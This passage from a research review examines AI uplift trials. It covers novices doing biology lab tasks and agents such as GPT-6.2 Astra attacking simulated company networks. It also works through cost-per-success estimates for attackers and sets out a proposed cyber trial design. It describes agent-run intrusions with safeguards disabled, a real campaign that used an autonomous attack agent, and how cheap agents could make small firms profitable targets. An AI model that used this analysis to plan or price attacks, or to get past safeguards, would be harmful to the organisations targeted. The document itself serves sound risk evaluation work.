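Rodriguez, Mak and Admans report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. They expect trials with newer models to find more uplift. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), which tests whether models can design a complete cloning experiment, gives a reason for caution. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, produced a workable procedure in 27% of attempts and failed all ten attempts at 14 of the 50 tasks.

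The two findings are compatible. Participants in the trial chose from a short list of ready-made pieces, which is much easier than designing a whole experiment. The remaining errors on the harder test were mostly near misses that an experienced molecular biologist would routinely catch. Ten attempts would be much less useful to a novice, who cannot quickly tell which design will work.

### How participants used the models

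Participants may also have used the models less effectively than they could have. They sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but total use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the pieces of words that models process). About 40% of the group had no recorded image uploads, although a photograph of a dish or an instrument is an obvious way to ask for help. The share who never uploaded an image is probably somewhat lower, because the researchers could not count images uploaded to Claude, which accounted for about a quarter of all use.

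In Zhang and colleagues' trial of screen-based tasks, novices gained far more from models than they did in the laboratory. Models working alone often outscored the novices using them, so the novices were not using all the help available.

In the Active Site trial, neither the number of tokens nor the number of images predicted success at cell culture, the only task with enough successes to test. If weak use were the whole explanation, heavy users should have done better. The researchers take this finding as evidence against a simple link between amount of use and results. The evidence is thin because the trial did not assign participants to use the models more or less. Struggling participants may have asked more questions, which would hide a real benefit. The estimate for tokens is also imprecise. An increase of one standard deviation in use was associated with 1.39 times the odds of success,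 with an interval from 0.71 to 2.73.

Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with models became less convinced that AI was helping them, while those without models became more convinced that it would have helped.

### The Los Alamos pilot

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a much smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted the three-day task of making harmless bacteria produce a precursor of insulin. All ten could use the internet, and five, chosen at random, could also use OpenAI's o1.

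| Outcome | With o1 | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Laboratory analysis confirmed the product | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

The model's users did better in every row, but too few people took part for the differences to mean much. If o1 made no difference, its users would still lead by at least as much as in the second row half the time, by chance. Even if all five o1 users had finished, compared with three of five in the internet group, a lead that large would arise by chance more than a fifth of the time, so no result could have been statistically significant once those three had succeeded.

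Specialists also gave hints to people who got stuck. The hints helped the researchers observe how participants handled each stage, but they gave the internet group help that a lone attacker would not have. Romero-Severson and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain why the task looked easy without AI.

They suggest choosing tasks that almost nobody can complete without a model. This is reasonable for a very small trial, because each success with the model stands out. The risk is that the tasks may be too hard even with a model. In the Active Site trial, almost nobody completed the core tasks with or without one.

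The pilot's observations are more useful than its success rates. In early sessions, the team tried a version of ChatGPT that could see and talk, and it repeatedly told people to press a red button on machines that had none. Volunteers found the voice and video distracting and went back to text. The o1 model did not make this mistake, but some users said its long answers slowed them down. Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that uplift studies should concentrate on such details instead of statistical significance. Close observation can show how a model helps or misleads people, but deciding whether it is too dangerous to release also requires an estimate of how much it helps.

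### Novices or trained biologists

Critics of the Active Site trial argue that it studied the wrong people. People with laboratory training know what to ask, can recognise a bad answer and may need help with only one or two steps. They would benefit from a better model before novices do, so by the time a trial finds uplift among novices, the danger from trained people may have existed for years. Past cases support this argument. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had members with graduate training in biology, and the FBI concluded that a senior American biodefence researcher sent the anthrax letters of 2001.

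The number of successful attacks a model adds depends on how many people would try and how much the model raises their chance of success. People often point out that novices far outnumber biologists, but a small group can still add more attacks than a large one. If 100 novices would try and a model raises their chance of success from 0.1% to 0.2%, it adds 0.1 successful attacks on average. If only two trained people would try but the model raises their chance from 10% to 20%, it adds 0.2. Nobody knows the real numbers, and a trial can estimate only the change in the chance of success.

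In an essay for METR, Luca Righetti, one of the trial's two senior authors, largely accepts the criticism. He writes that the trial directly addressed only the threat of a novice using AI to do laboratory work they otherwise couldn't do. He thinks trials with teams of experts are essential and wants researchers to start piloting them now, but he expects them to be much harder to run. Experts are hard to recruit, success is hard to define when the research is new, and the work needs stricter oversight because the results could be dangerous.

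The existing evidence suggests that trained people would gain something from using a model, but it doesn't show how much. In Anthropic's planning trials, biologists with doctorates wrote considerably better plans with a model. The cloning errors also suggest a gain, because a trained person would catch errors of that kind. In the Active Site trial, prior experience made no clear difference to how much models helped with cell culture, but very few participants had much experience, so this result is inconclusive.

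Critics have proposed having each expert do two similar tasks, one with a model and one without, in random order. This would account for the large differences in ability between experts, as METR's experiments with programmers did. In a laboratory, though, experts would learn from the first task, and finding two tasks of equal difficulty would take a lot of piloting.

Righetti would like large trials to run about every six months. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million and occupied a team of four for more than a year, and the AI companies released four new leading models while it ran. He thinks finding skilled staff is a bigger obstacle than money, because adding another model to an existing trial costs little.

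Active Site has said that it will repeat the trial and that it could extend the method to people such as doctoral students. *Active Site*, a profile by the research training programme MATS, lists randomised laboratory trials among the current work of Active Site's director. But by early December 2026, Active Site did not appear to have published a trial with 2026 models or with trained participants.

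## AI agents that carry out attack tasks themselves

Someone attacking a network with a chatbot's help still does most of the work. They have to decide what to ask, carry out the chatbot's suggestions and notice when something has failed. With an agent, the user can state a goal and leave the model to plan the steps, run the software and try again after errors, so the result depends less on the user's skill.

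This changes who gains most. In the invented figures below, the agent does equally well for everyone because it does the whole task.

| Success rate | Novices | Technical users |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 2% | 20% |
| With a chatbot | 10% | 35% |
| With an agent | 60% | 60% |

The chatbot adds 8 points for novices and 15 for technical users, while the agent adds 58 and 40. Even a trial that measured the chatbot's effect perfectly could be a poor guide to what the same novices could do with an agent.

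When an agent needs no help, its uplift is its success rate minus the rate people achieve without it. Researchers need human participants only to measure the second rate, which changes more slowly, so they can test each new model without recruiting anyone.

### RAND's re-test

In RAND's re-test, published in June 2026, Claude Code solved each challenge from the human trial in under an hour. The total cost was less than $20, and writing the prompts required no knowledge of hacking. Sperisen and colleagues used models that were publicly available in April and stepped in only when a process stopped responding.

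The researchers conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve these challenges. That is probably right, since a chatbot can explain the installation, but no novices took part in the study. The researchers knew that each challenge had a solution and could recognise when the agent was stuck. Giving novices the same agent would test the conclusion directly, and the trial would be fairly quick because each challenge takes under an hour.

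The re-test also had no human control group of its own. It used newer models as agents, while the earlier trial used older models as chatbots, so comparing the two cannot show how much of the improvement came from better models and how much from letting them act. This matters little for judging what attackers can do today, but for forecasting, researchers would need to run the 2025 models as agents and the 2026 models as chatbots.

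The targets were vulnerable systems that nobody was defending, so the results are most relevant to systems whose owners have not fixed known flaws. Sperisen and colleagues expect unskilled people to be able to exploit many such systems very soon, if they cannot already. For better-protected targets, they call for tests with active defenders, who may also be using AI. Such tests cost more, and their results depend on how good the defenders are.

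One model also used progress that another model had already made on the same system, which saved time and money. Sperisen and colleagues see this as a risk for organisations that only partly clean up after an attack. It is also a problem for testers, because an agent that starts from another's progress will look cheaper and more capable than it is.

### The hardest simulated network

Agents' results on simulated networks improved quickly during 2026. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. According to the AI Security Institute (AISI), the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

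In December, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gave results for a much harder network. Zero Energy imitates the systems of a company that does sensitive commercial research. Its designers followed many standard defensive practices and, unlike in earlier tests, did not plant a route for the models to find. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the times and costs:

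| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

Twelve successes in twelve runs are strong evidence of a high success rate, although the 95% confidence interval extends down to 74%. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, might have succeeded with more time or different prompts.

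AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards for the test, so the results show what the models can do rather than what a member of the public could get them to do. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards and reserves a more permissive version for approved security users.

A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. The models had no login details, but they started roughly where an attacker would be after gaining initial access, so the test provides little evidence about whether they could break in from outside. AISI plans to test starting from outside and starting from inside separately.

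The network had automated security controls but no staff to detect and respond to intruders, so an attack that took 15 hours and raised many alarms could still succeed. A good security team might have stopped it. The network was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, which left fewer ways in but also less to search. The models had no internet access and could not look anything up or download tools, which made the task harder than a real attack in this respect.

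Some press coverage contrasted the fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes, with the five months AISI spent building the network. As Thesis9 points out, this compares passing a test with building it. A fair comparison would require results from people attacking the same network. Without them, nobody can calculate the exact uplift, but for novices who would almost certainly fail unaided, the uplift would be close to the agent's success rate under these conditions.

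### Adding an AI-alone group

Most uplift trials compare people who have AI with people who do not. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend a third condition, in which the AI does the task alone. This shows whether people contributed anything or just passed on the model's work. They also propose a synergy ratio:

S = (performance of humans with AI) ÷ (performance of humans alone or AI alone, whichever is better)

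A synergy ratio above 1 means people and AI together do better than either alone. Suppose people alone succeed at an attack task 20% of the time, an agent alone succeeds 60% of the time, and people working with the agent succeed 45% of the time because they sometimes overrule it when it is right. The uplift ratio is 45 ÷ 20 = 2.25, and the synergy ratio is 45 ÷ 60 = 0.75.

A trial without the AI-alone group would show a gain of 25 points. But all of these people could have succeeded 60% of the time by letting the agent work alone, a gain of 40 points. The trial's result would correctly describe how people used the agent that day but understate what they could achieve with it. Attackers are likely to discover the better method, especially if they share advice.

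Novices in the Scale AI and SecureBio biology study, who gained a great deal from models, often scored below the models alone. Zhang and colleagues give these results:

| Problem set | Novices with models | Best model alone | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 25% | 49% | 0.51 |
| LAB-Bench (biology research questions) | 42% | 61% | 0.70 |
| Laboratory work with human pathogens | 41% | 41%* | 1.00 |
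| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard academic questions) | 28% | 21% | 1.32 |

*Average across models.

The first two ratios are somewhat unfair to the novices, who could not know in advance which model would score highest. The last ratio may overstate how well the novices did, because a few participants found questions from Humanity's Last Exam posted online. The researchers stopped collecting data on that exam early for this reason.

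Zhang and colleagues suggest that novices relied on the models too little. About 83% tried to verify the models' answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Participants who deferred to the models more tended to do better. This is only a correlation, because the study did not randomise how much people deferred, but it is plausible that beginners would sometimes replace a model's right answer with a wrong one.

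People can also supply what an agent lacks. In the network experiment by Yu and colleagues, the agent alone never reached the internal machines, so testing it alone would have shown no danger there. But 65% of people with the agent found a weakness in those machines, compared with 15% of people without it. The synergy ratio for that step is 65 ÷ 15, or 4.3.

The result of the comparison can depend on the time limit. Anthropic entered Claude in a hacking contest for technology companies in June 2025, with about 180 teams. Claude solved 13 of 30 challenges in the first hour and rose to fourth place, but it solved only two more over the next two days and finished 39th. By late 2026 some models could keep making progress for much longer, as the median times on Zero Energy show.

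"AI alone" also involves some human work, because someone has to write the first prompt and connect the model to its tools. If experts do this, the result may not apply to novices. Researchers therefore need to report who set up the agent, as well as how much time and computing power it had.

### Cost per success

A success rate for a single attempt is less informative when the attacker can simply run the agent again. What matters then is how much the attacker has to spend, on average, to succeed once. Let c be the average cost of an attempt and p its chance of success. The attacker pays c, and with probability 1 − p has to start again, so the expected cost E is:

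E = c + (1 − p) × E

Solving for E gives:

expected cost per success = c ÷ p

Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, already uses this measure in *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*. The models solved nine of ten challenges, and Irregular reported an expected cost for each of the nine. If a model never solves a challenge, p is zero and the measure has no finite value.

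An attacker without the skill could instead hire someone who has it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete The Last Ones. The example below uses that estimate and Claude Mythos Preview's 30% success rate. It also assumes that each attempt by the agent costs $100, and that a specialist charges $100 an hour and succeeds 80% of the time.

| | Agent | Hired specialist |
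|---|---|---|
| Cost per attempt | $100 | $2,000 |
| Success rate | 30% | 80% |
| Average attempts per success | 3.3 | 1.25 |
| Cost per success | $333 | $2,500 |
| Cost per success if each failure costs another $1,000 | $2,667 | $2,750 |

The agent fails more often than the specialist but costs less than a seventh as much per success. It succeeded in three of ten attempts, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 65% for its true success rate. Its cost per success could therefore be anywhere from $150 to $1,500, but even $1,500 is well below the specialist's cost.

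This advantage almost disappears in the last row. A failed attack may alert the victim or force the attacker to replace servers and accounts. The agent fails 2.3 times for each success and the specialist 0.25 times, so expensive failures add far more to the agent's cost per success. Tests without active defenders leave out much of this cost, so they will tend to make unreliable agents look cheaper than they are.

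The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, but an agent that lacks a needed ability may fail every time on the same target. Researchers can check for this by running the agent several times on each of many targets. Suppose one agent always succeeds on half the targets and never on the rest, while another succeeds half the time on every target. Their average success rates are the same, but only the second agent benefits from retrying.

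The cost of an attempt has to be the mean over all attempts, including failures. AISI's $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra is a median, and the mean could be higher if a few runs were very expensive. The cheapest run cost an estimated $50, so costs varied. The $168 also leaves out whatever an attacker would have to spend to get past the safeguards that AISI disabled.

A specialist's normal wage only roughly indicates what hiring one for a crime would cost. Most specialists would refuse, and those who agreed might charge more for the risk or cheat the buyer. Some attackers cannot hire a specialist at any price they can afford, so an agent gives them a new ability rather than saving them money. For others, an existing attack tool may be cheaper than either a specialist or an agent. In each case, the right comparison is with the cheapest other method the attacker could actually use.

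Cost per success can fall even if the cost per attempt stays the same. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in tests on real software and hardware, the success rate on hard challenges rose from 17% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% with GPT-6 Astra. At an equal cost per attempt, this would cut the cost per success by 56%. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, "Elite", so GPT-6 Astra's perfect record on Zero Energy does not mean it can break into every system.

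Lower costs can also make new victims profitable to attack. Irregular's *Offense at Scale* argues that many organisations are safe mainly because skilled attackers are scarce and have more valuable targets. Its example is a software company with 50 employees. If breaking into such a company were worth $1,000 to a criminal, the specialist in the example would be too expensive, but the agent, at $333, would leave a profit. A trial that measures only the success rate on one fixed target would miss this effect.

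### What people still have to do

One of the two ways a model can meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target "given only a high level desired goal". A person still supplies that goal, and in most tests the researchers also choose the target and define what counts as success.

Choosing targets well takes knowledge that these tests rarely measure. A criminal has to work out which organisations hold something valuable, are likely to pay and can be attacked without drawing too much police attention. Agents may take over part of this work too. In one of Irregular's tests, agents had a wide area to search and had to find and prioritise targets. Retrieving a hidden string still gave them a clear sign of success. Irregular expects results on real systems to be less consistent, since progress there is gradual and harder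 to recognise.

Supervising agents can also require skill, as the weaker teams' results in Hack The Box's 2025 contest suggest. The RAND re-test indicates that this skill matters less with newer agents, at least on short tasks.

*The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks*, from the policy research institute IAPS, describes a real campaign in which attackers used Claude Code to build a partly autonomous agent that needed little human direction. It notes that people normally spend hours or days carrying out the stages of such an operation. An agent that does most of this work can let the same team attack more targets, even if people still make the main decisions. Irregular similarly argues that a model can change the cost of an attack by reliably doing steps that used to require a specialist, even if it can't complete the whole attack.

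After a break-in, the attacker still has to turn access into money or some other gain, for instance by selling stolen data or negotiating a ransom. Suppose a criminal spends $5,000 on each attack that pays off, with $2,500 going to the break-in and $2,500 to choosing the victim, collecting the payment and hiding the money. If an agent cuts the cost of the break-in by 87%, to $333, the total falls to $2,833, a saving of only 43%. For a spy who only wants to read the victim's files, the break-in may be nearly the whole cost, so the saving would be close to 87%.

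## Workplace and attack results compared, and how to design better trials

The table below compares the main results. Where the data allow, the last column converts them to a common scale, the gain from AI in standard deviations of performance.

| Field | Study | Participants | Baseline | Outcome | Effect (95% interval) | Standard deviations (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Noy and Zhang | 453 professionals | No ChatGPT provided | Time to write a document | Time ratio 0.60 | |
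| Work | Peng and colleagues | 95 freelance programmers | Web search | Finishing a web server | +7 points (−11 to +25) | 0.22 (−0.29 to 0.73) |
| Work | Peng and colleagues | The 70 who finished | Web search | Time taken | Time ratio 0.44 (0.11 to 0.79) | |
| Work | Becker and colleagues | 16 experienced programmers | Search engines | Time per job | Time ratio 1.19 (1.02 to 1.39) | |
| Work | Harvard Business School | Consultants | No AI | Solving a case in which GPT-4 missed clues | −14 points | −0.45 |
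| Work | Cruces and colleagues | 1,174 adults | No AI | Quality of a business email | | 1.24 (less educated), 0.83 (more educated) |
| Work | Maier and colleagues | 14 studies of programmers | Varied | Varied | | 0.33 (0.09 to 0.58) |
| Cyber | Yu and colleagues | 40 penetration testers | Standard attack tools | Finding a weakness on an internal machine | +50 points (+20 to +69) | 1.30 (0.45 to 2.14) |
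| Cyber | Aguirre and colleagues | Novices among 157 people | No AI | Completing the easiest attack chain | +18 points | |
| Cyber | Heiding and colleagues | 52 email recipients | Generic spam | Clicking a link | +42 points (+17 to +61) | 1.21 (0.42 to 2.00) |
| Cyber | Heiding and colleagues | 50 email recipients | An expert's email | Clicking a link | −0.4 points (−28 to +27) | −0.01 (−0.62 to 0.61) |
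| Biology | Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Search without AI summaries | Accuracy on written problems | +12 points (about +7 to +22) | 0.79 (0.53 to 1.06) |
| Biology | Active Site | 153 novices | Internet without AI | Completing three core laboratory tasks | −1.4 points (−9.9 to +6.9) | −0.14 (−0.89 to 0.61) |
| Biology | Active Site | 153 novices | Internet without AI | Cell culture | +13.6 points (−1.8 to +28.1) | 0.32 (−0.04 to 0.68) |
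| Biology | Mouton and colleagues | 12 teams | Internet | Plan rating from 1 to 9 | −0.2 (−1.2 to +0.8) | |
| Biology, chemistry and nuclear | Gupta and colleagues | 527 non-experts | Traditional search engine | Ratings of attack plans | Material gain in the radiological field only | |

For results on success or accuracy, the conversion starts from the odds ratio:

gain in standard deviations = ln(odds ratio) × √3 ÷ π

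The formula treats success as performance above a cut-off and assumes that performance follows a roughly bell-shaped curve. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* describes the Active Site trial, in which 53 of 77 people with models and 42 of 76 without them succeeded at cell culture. The odds ratio is 1.79, which the formula converts to a gain of 0.32 standard deviations. The intervals for the network experiment come from its published counts and ignore the pairing of participants.

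A blank cell means that a number needed for the conversion is missing. Converting a time ratio requires the spread of completion times, and converting a plan rating requires the spread of ratings across plans. RAND's summary of its cyber trial gives the 18-point gain but not the two success rates behind it. A rise from 5% to 23% would be 0.96 standard deviations, while a rise from 41% to 59% would be 0.40.

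Some of the apparent disagreement between workplace and attack trials comes from what they measured. Three of the seven workplace results in the table measure time, while all the attack results measure success, accuracy or the quality of plans. The Copilot trial measured both time and success and found a clear time saving but no clear change in success, so the two kinds of result can differ even within one trial. On the common scale, the estimates run from −0.45 to 1.24 for work and from −0.14 to 1.30 for attack tasks. These ranges are similar, so the table gives no reason to think AI helps less with attacks than with ordinary work.

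### Why the results disagree

The evidence can separate two causes from the others, the baseline and the kind of task, because individual studies varied each one while keeping the population and the model the same.

The baseline changed the result of the phishing experiment, where the same AI-written emails did 42 points better than generic spam but no better than an expert's email. But differences in baseline cannot explain why the biology trials disagree, because all their comparison groups had the internet and little or no AI.

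Consultants from one firm, using the same model, did better on a product-development exercise and worse on the case with hidden clues, so the kind of task clearly matters. Identifying which feature of a task is responsible is harder. In the Active Site trial, the odds ratio was 1.79 for cell culture and 0.82 for cloning, but if models helped equally with both tasks, a gap that large would arise by chance about 15% of the time, treating the two results as independent.

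Hands-on work is a plausible reason why novices gained less in the laboratory trial than on the written problems in the study by Zhang and colleagues. Both studies used models from mid-2025 and let the comparison group search the web without AI. Even in cell culture, the laboratory task with the clearest gain, novices gained less than half as much as on the written problems, and a gap that large would arise by chance only about 4% of the time. However, the participants also differed, since most of those who did the written problems could program. The explanation also doesn't fit the results within the laboratory trial well, because models seemed to help most with cell culture, which depends heavily on manual skill.

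The laboratory tasks show no clear relationship between a task's difficulty and how much models help. Ordered from the task most people completed without a model to the one fewest completed, the odds ratios are 1.30, 1.79, 0.82, 1.65 and 1.65. But difficulty does determine whether a trial can detect an effect, as the floor effect on RAND's harder attack chains showed.

In the network experiment, AI appears to have helped more people through one bottleneck, reaching the internal machines, without taking them any further afterwards. Among those who reached these machines, the 13 with AI found weaknesses on an average of 7.8 machines across the whole network, and the three without AI on 8.0. But those three were probably unusually skilled, which would hide any later help from AI. The highest individual score in the experiment, 158 points, also belonged to someone working without AI.

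Refusals are unlikely to be the main reason for the weak laboratory result, because the models in that trial had no safety classifiers. Refusals may matter more in the cyber trials. Yu and colleagues chose a model partly because it could help with authorised testing without frequent safety interruptions, and they found a large effect. In RAND's trial, half of the people with AI encountered refusals, and the effects were mostly not significant. But the two trials also differed in participants, tasks and the form of AI used, so the comparison cannot show how much refusals contributed.

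The evidence on skill with AI is mixed. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026), a study of capture-the-flag players, reports that experts wrote more detailed prompts, while novices' poor prompts led to errors and failed tasks. Experts know which technical details to include because they know security, so the study cannot separate that knowledge from skill with AI or show whether better prompting alone would have helped the novices.

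In the Active Site trial, people with more experience of language models gained no more from them in cell culture. Each additional standard deviation of experience multiplied the odds ratio for access to a model by 0.57, with an interval from 0.28 to 1.16. A large advantage from experience is therefore unlikely, but the experience was self-reported, and a four-hour course before the trial had probably narrowed the differences.

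The largest change in results on the same tasks was between RAND's trial with 2025 chatbots and the 2026 re-test by Sperisen and colleagues. Newer models probably explain part of this change, but the re-test also used agents instead of chatbots, so we cannot separate the two effects. METR's experiments with programmers also suggest improvement, but the second is unreliable because many developers withheld tasks from it.

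### Problems specific to language models

Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 people, grouped the difficulties they described into nine challenges, and rated how much each challenge comes from the nature of language models. Only the possibility that the model changes during the study received the highest rating.

If a model is updated during a trial and everyone with AI gets the new version on the same day, the comparison between groups remains fair, but the result describes a changing product instead of one model. If some participants get the new version before others, people in the same group are receiving different treatments. The Active Site trial added GPT-5 on day 28 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35 of its 39 sessions, so its result describes the leading models available over that summer. Paskov and colleagues propose that companies guarantee access to a fixed, labelled version for the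 length of a study, through a secure research system if necessary. Researchers can keep a fixed copy of a downloadable model themselves.

Comparison groups may also use AI secretly. One interviewee contrasted this with drug trials, where people who aren't given the drug usually can't get it. Suppose a model raises success from 20% to 40%, and a quarter of the comparison group breaks the rules and uses it. That group's success rate rises to 25%, the measured gain falls from 20 percentage points to 15, and the trial needs almost twice as many people to detect it.

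The proposed remedies include locked-down laptops, blocked websites, separate rooms and an "amnesty" after the study, when participants can admit to using AI without penalty. Some interviewees would also remove rule-breakers from the data. Removing them can introduce a new bias, because people who cheat may be more determined than other participants or get stuck more often. A safer approach is to keep everyone in their randomly assigned group and use the admissions to correct the estimate, as in the writing trial. Paskov and colleagues also note that large rewards for success make participants behave more like motivated attackers but give the comparison group a stronger reason to cheat.

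Participants always know whether they are talking to a chatbot, so their expectations can affect how hard they try. Researchers can hide who is in which group from the people who assess the results, but this doesn't change what participants expect. These expectations are less of a problem when a trial is meant to reflect real attacks, because a real attacker also knows that AI is available, and the confidence to begin may be part of the uplift. They are more of a problem when researchers want to compare models, but researchers can then give both groups AI through the same interface without revealing which model each group is using.

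The hardest problem to fix is that students and professionals stand in for attackers. Paskov and colleagues list three remedies for it: natural experiments, AI agents that act as participants in pilot studies, and adjustments to the data afterwards. Companies often release products in stages, so a natural experiment could compare detected misuse in regions that received a model early and late. This would at least study real attackers, but they can disguise where they are, and the company would count only those it caught. AI agents can find broken tasks cheaply, but they can't show how a criminal would behave. Adjusting the data helps only if the trial included people who resemble the attackers in the ways that matter.

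### How many people a trial needs

The Active Site researchers planned for 18.8% of people to complete the core tasks without models and 40.4% with them. They needed about 75 people per group for a 90% chance of detecting that difference, using a one-sided test. The actual rate without models was 6.6%. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference with a two-sided 5% test, the number of people per group is approximately:

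n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with the model. For a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%:

n = 7.85 × (0.0616 + 0.1146) ÷ 0.0044 ≈ 320

The trial's groups had 76 and 77 people, about a quarter of that. The researchers later calculated that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

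The planning error came mainly from two tasks. The researchers had assumed that, without a model, 58.5% of people would succeed at cloning and 42% at virus production, but only 18% and 12% did. A pilot with 20 people could have exposed the cloning error, because the researchers would have expected about 12 successes and seen about four. Specialists and experienced forecasters were closer but still too optimistic, predicting completion rates of 12% and 27% for the core tasks.

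The required size depends heavily on the smallest effect that matters. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend at least 95% power for that effect. With 6.6% success in the comparison group, the approximate numbers per group are:

| Effect to detect | 80% power | 95% power |
|---|---|---|
| Five times the success rate | 30 | 50 |
| Three times | 100 | 160 |
| Twice | 320 | 530 |
| 1.5 times | 1,090 | 1,800 |

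The laboratory trial was therefore large enough to detect a fivefold effect, but far too small to detect a doubling. Choosing a task with a higher success rate also reduces the number of participants needed. Detecting a rise from 20% to 40% takes only about 80 people per group.

### Showing that uplift is small

Small trials often produce non-significant results even when the effect is large, so a non-significant result does not mean the difference is zero. To claim that uplift is small, researchers need an equivalence test, as Vaccaro and colleagues recommend.

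The usual method uses two one-sided tests. Researchers choose a limit, such as ten percentage points, then test separately whether the data rule out a gain of at least that size and a loss of at least that size. If both tests succeed at the 5% level, the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −10 and +10 points. For a safety decision, only the upper limit matters, because a model that makes attackers less effective is not a danger.

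The laboratory trial shows why it matters whether the limit is set in points or as a ratio. The 95% interval for the core tasks ends at a gain of 6.9 points, so the data rule out a gain of ten points. The interval for the risk ratio ends at 2.62, so they do not rule out a doubling. We can therefore conclude from the same 153 people that uplift was small if the limit is ten points, but not if it is a doubling. For cell culture, the interval extends to 28.1 points, so the data do not rule out even a ten-point gain.

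Researchers should therefore set the limit before they see the data and explain it in terms of expected harm. They also need enough participants. If half succeed in both groups, a trial needs about 430 people per group for an 80% chance of showing that any difference is below ten percentage points. If 6.6% succeed, about 105 per group are enough, but a ten-point limit then allows the success rate to rise to two and a half times its original level.

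### False alarms and missed uplift

Gupta and colleagues guarded strictly against false alarms at Amazon by applying a Bonferroni correction and requiring two comparisons to agree. Vaccaro and colleagues consider missed uplift the more serious mistake and want researchers to publish both raw and corrected p-values.

A hypothetical trial measures 20 independent aspects of plan quality, and the model truly improves one of them by an amount that an uncorrected test would detect 80% of the time.

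| Rule for declaring uplift | False alarm if the model adds nothing | Chance of detecting the real gain |
|---|---|---|
| Any measure rises significantly at the 5% level | 40% | 80% |
| Any measure rises significantly after a Bonferroni correction | 2.5% | 41% |
| The same measure does so in two separate comparisons | Below 0.01% | 17% |
| One measure, chosen in advance, rises significantly at the 5% level | 2.5% | 80% |

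A rule like Amazon's would miss this gain five times out of six. Real trials would miss fewer gains if the model improved several measures at once, since each measure gives another chance of detection. But requiring the measured rise to reach a tenth of the scale makes misses more likely. If the true gain is exactly a tenth, the estimate will fall short about half the time in each comparison, no matter how many people take part.

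The uncorrected rule is hardly usable either, because it would flag 40% of harmless models. Choosing one main measure in advance avoids most of the conflict, if it is the right one. Researchers can still report the other measures as warning signs that need a second test.

The rule's strictness should also depend on what happens after an alarm. Acting is worthwhile when the probability of real uplift exceeds F ÷ (F + M), where F is the loss from a false alarm and M is the loss from a miss. If the loss from a miss is 50 times as large, the threshold is about 2%. Amazon responded to its radiological result with extra training and a better filter, which cost much less than cancelling a release. A lenient rule makes sense for such measures, but withholding a model calls for a stricter one.

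Luca Righetti's essay for METR adds that a company can strengthen a closed model's safeguards after release if a later trial finds a problem. Nobody can do this for a model whose weights are public, so missing a problem is more serious for these models and the case for a lenient rule is stronger.

### A feasible trial

The design below is for cyber tasks, which are quicker and cheaper to test than laboratory work. Its main idea, randomly assigning tasks instead of people, comes from METR's experiments with programmers.

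| Element | Specification |
|---|---|
| Participants | 75 novices and 75 technical people |
| Tasks | 12 attack steps on isolated practice networks, with up to 90 minutes for each |
| Condition A | Search engine without AI summaries, and standard attack tools |
| Condition B | The same, plus the best downloadable model as an agent |
| Condition C | The same as A, plus the new closed model as an agent, with its public safeguards |
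| Condition D | The same as C, with the safeguards removed |
| Assignment | Each person does three tasks in each condition, in random order |
| Main outcome | Success before time runs out or the network's monitoring shuts the participant out |
| Main comparison | C against B |
| Limit for equivalence | A gain of ten percentage points |
| AI alone | Ten runs of each model on every task |

Comparing C with B measures what the new model adds for someone who can already download a good one. Comparing either with A shows AI's total contribution, and comparing D with C shows how much the safeguards reduce uplift. Participants use the same interface in B, C and D and are not told which model they have. At the end, they guess which model they had, so the researchers can check whether refusals or writing style revealed it.

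Because each person works under every condition, differences in ability largely cancel out. Suppose 40% of attempts succeed with the downloadable model and 50% with the new one, and the correlation between one person's results on different tasks is 0.3. Each condition has 450 attempts, so the standard error of the difference is:

√[(0.24 + 0.25) × (1 − 0.3) ÷ 450] = 2.8 percentage points

This gives the trial 95% power to detect a ten-point gain. If the true gain varies between people with a standard deviation of 15 points, power falls to about 91%. A trial that gave each person one task in one condition would need about 2,550 people for 95% power. If the new model adds nothing, the smaller trial also has a more than 95% chance of ruling out a ten-point gain. It could detect a difference of about 15 points between the gains of novices and technical people, which RAND's trial was too small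 to do.

Participants may carry what they learn from AI on one task into the next, which would make the conditions look more alike. Random order spreads this effect evenly, and the researchers can check for it by analysing each person's first task separately. Everyone receives the same tasks, so nobody can hold back the ones where AI helps most, as METR's programmers did. People might still give up early without AI. A bonus for every success would discourage that, and locked-down machines would make it harder to cheat for the bonus.

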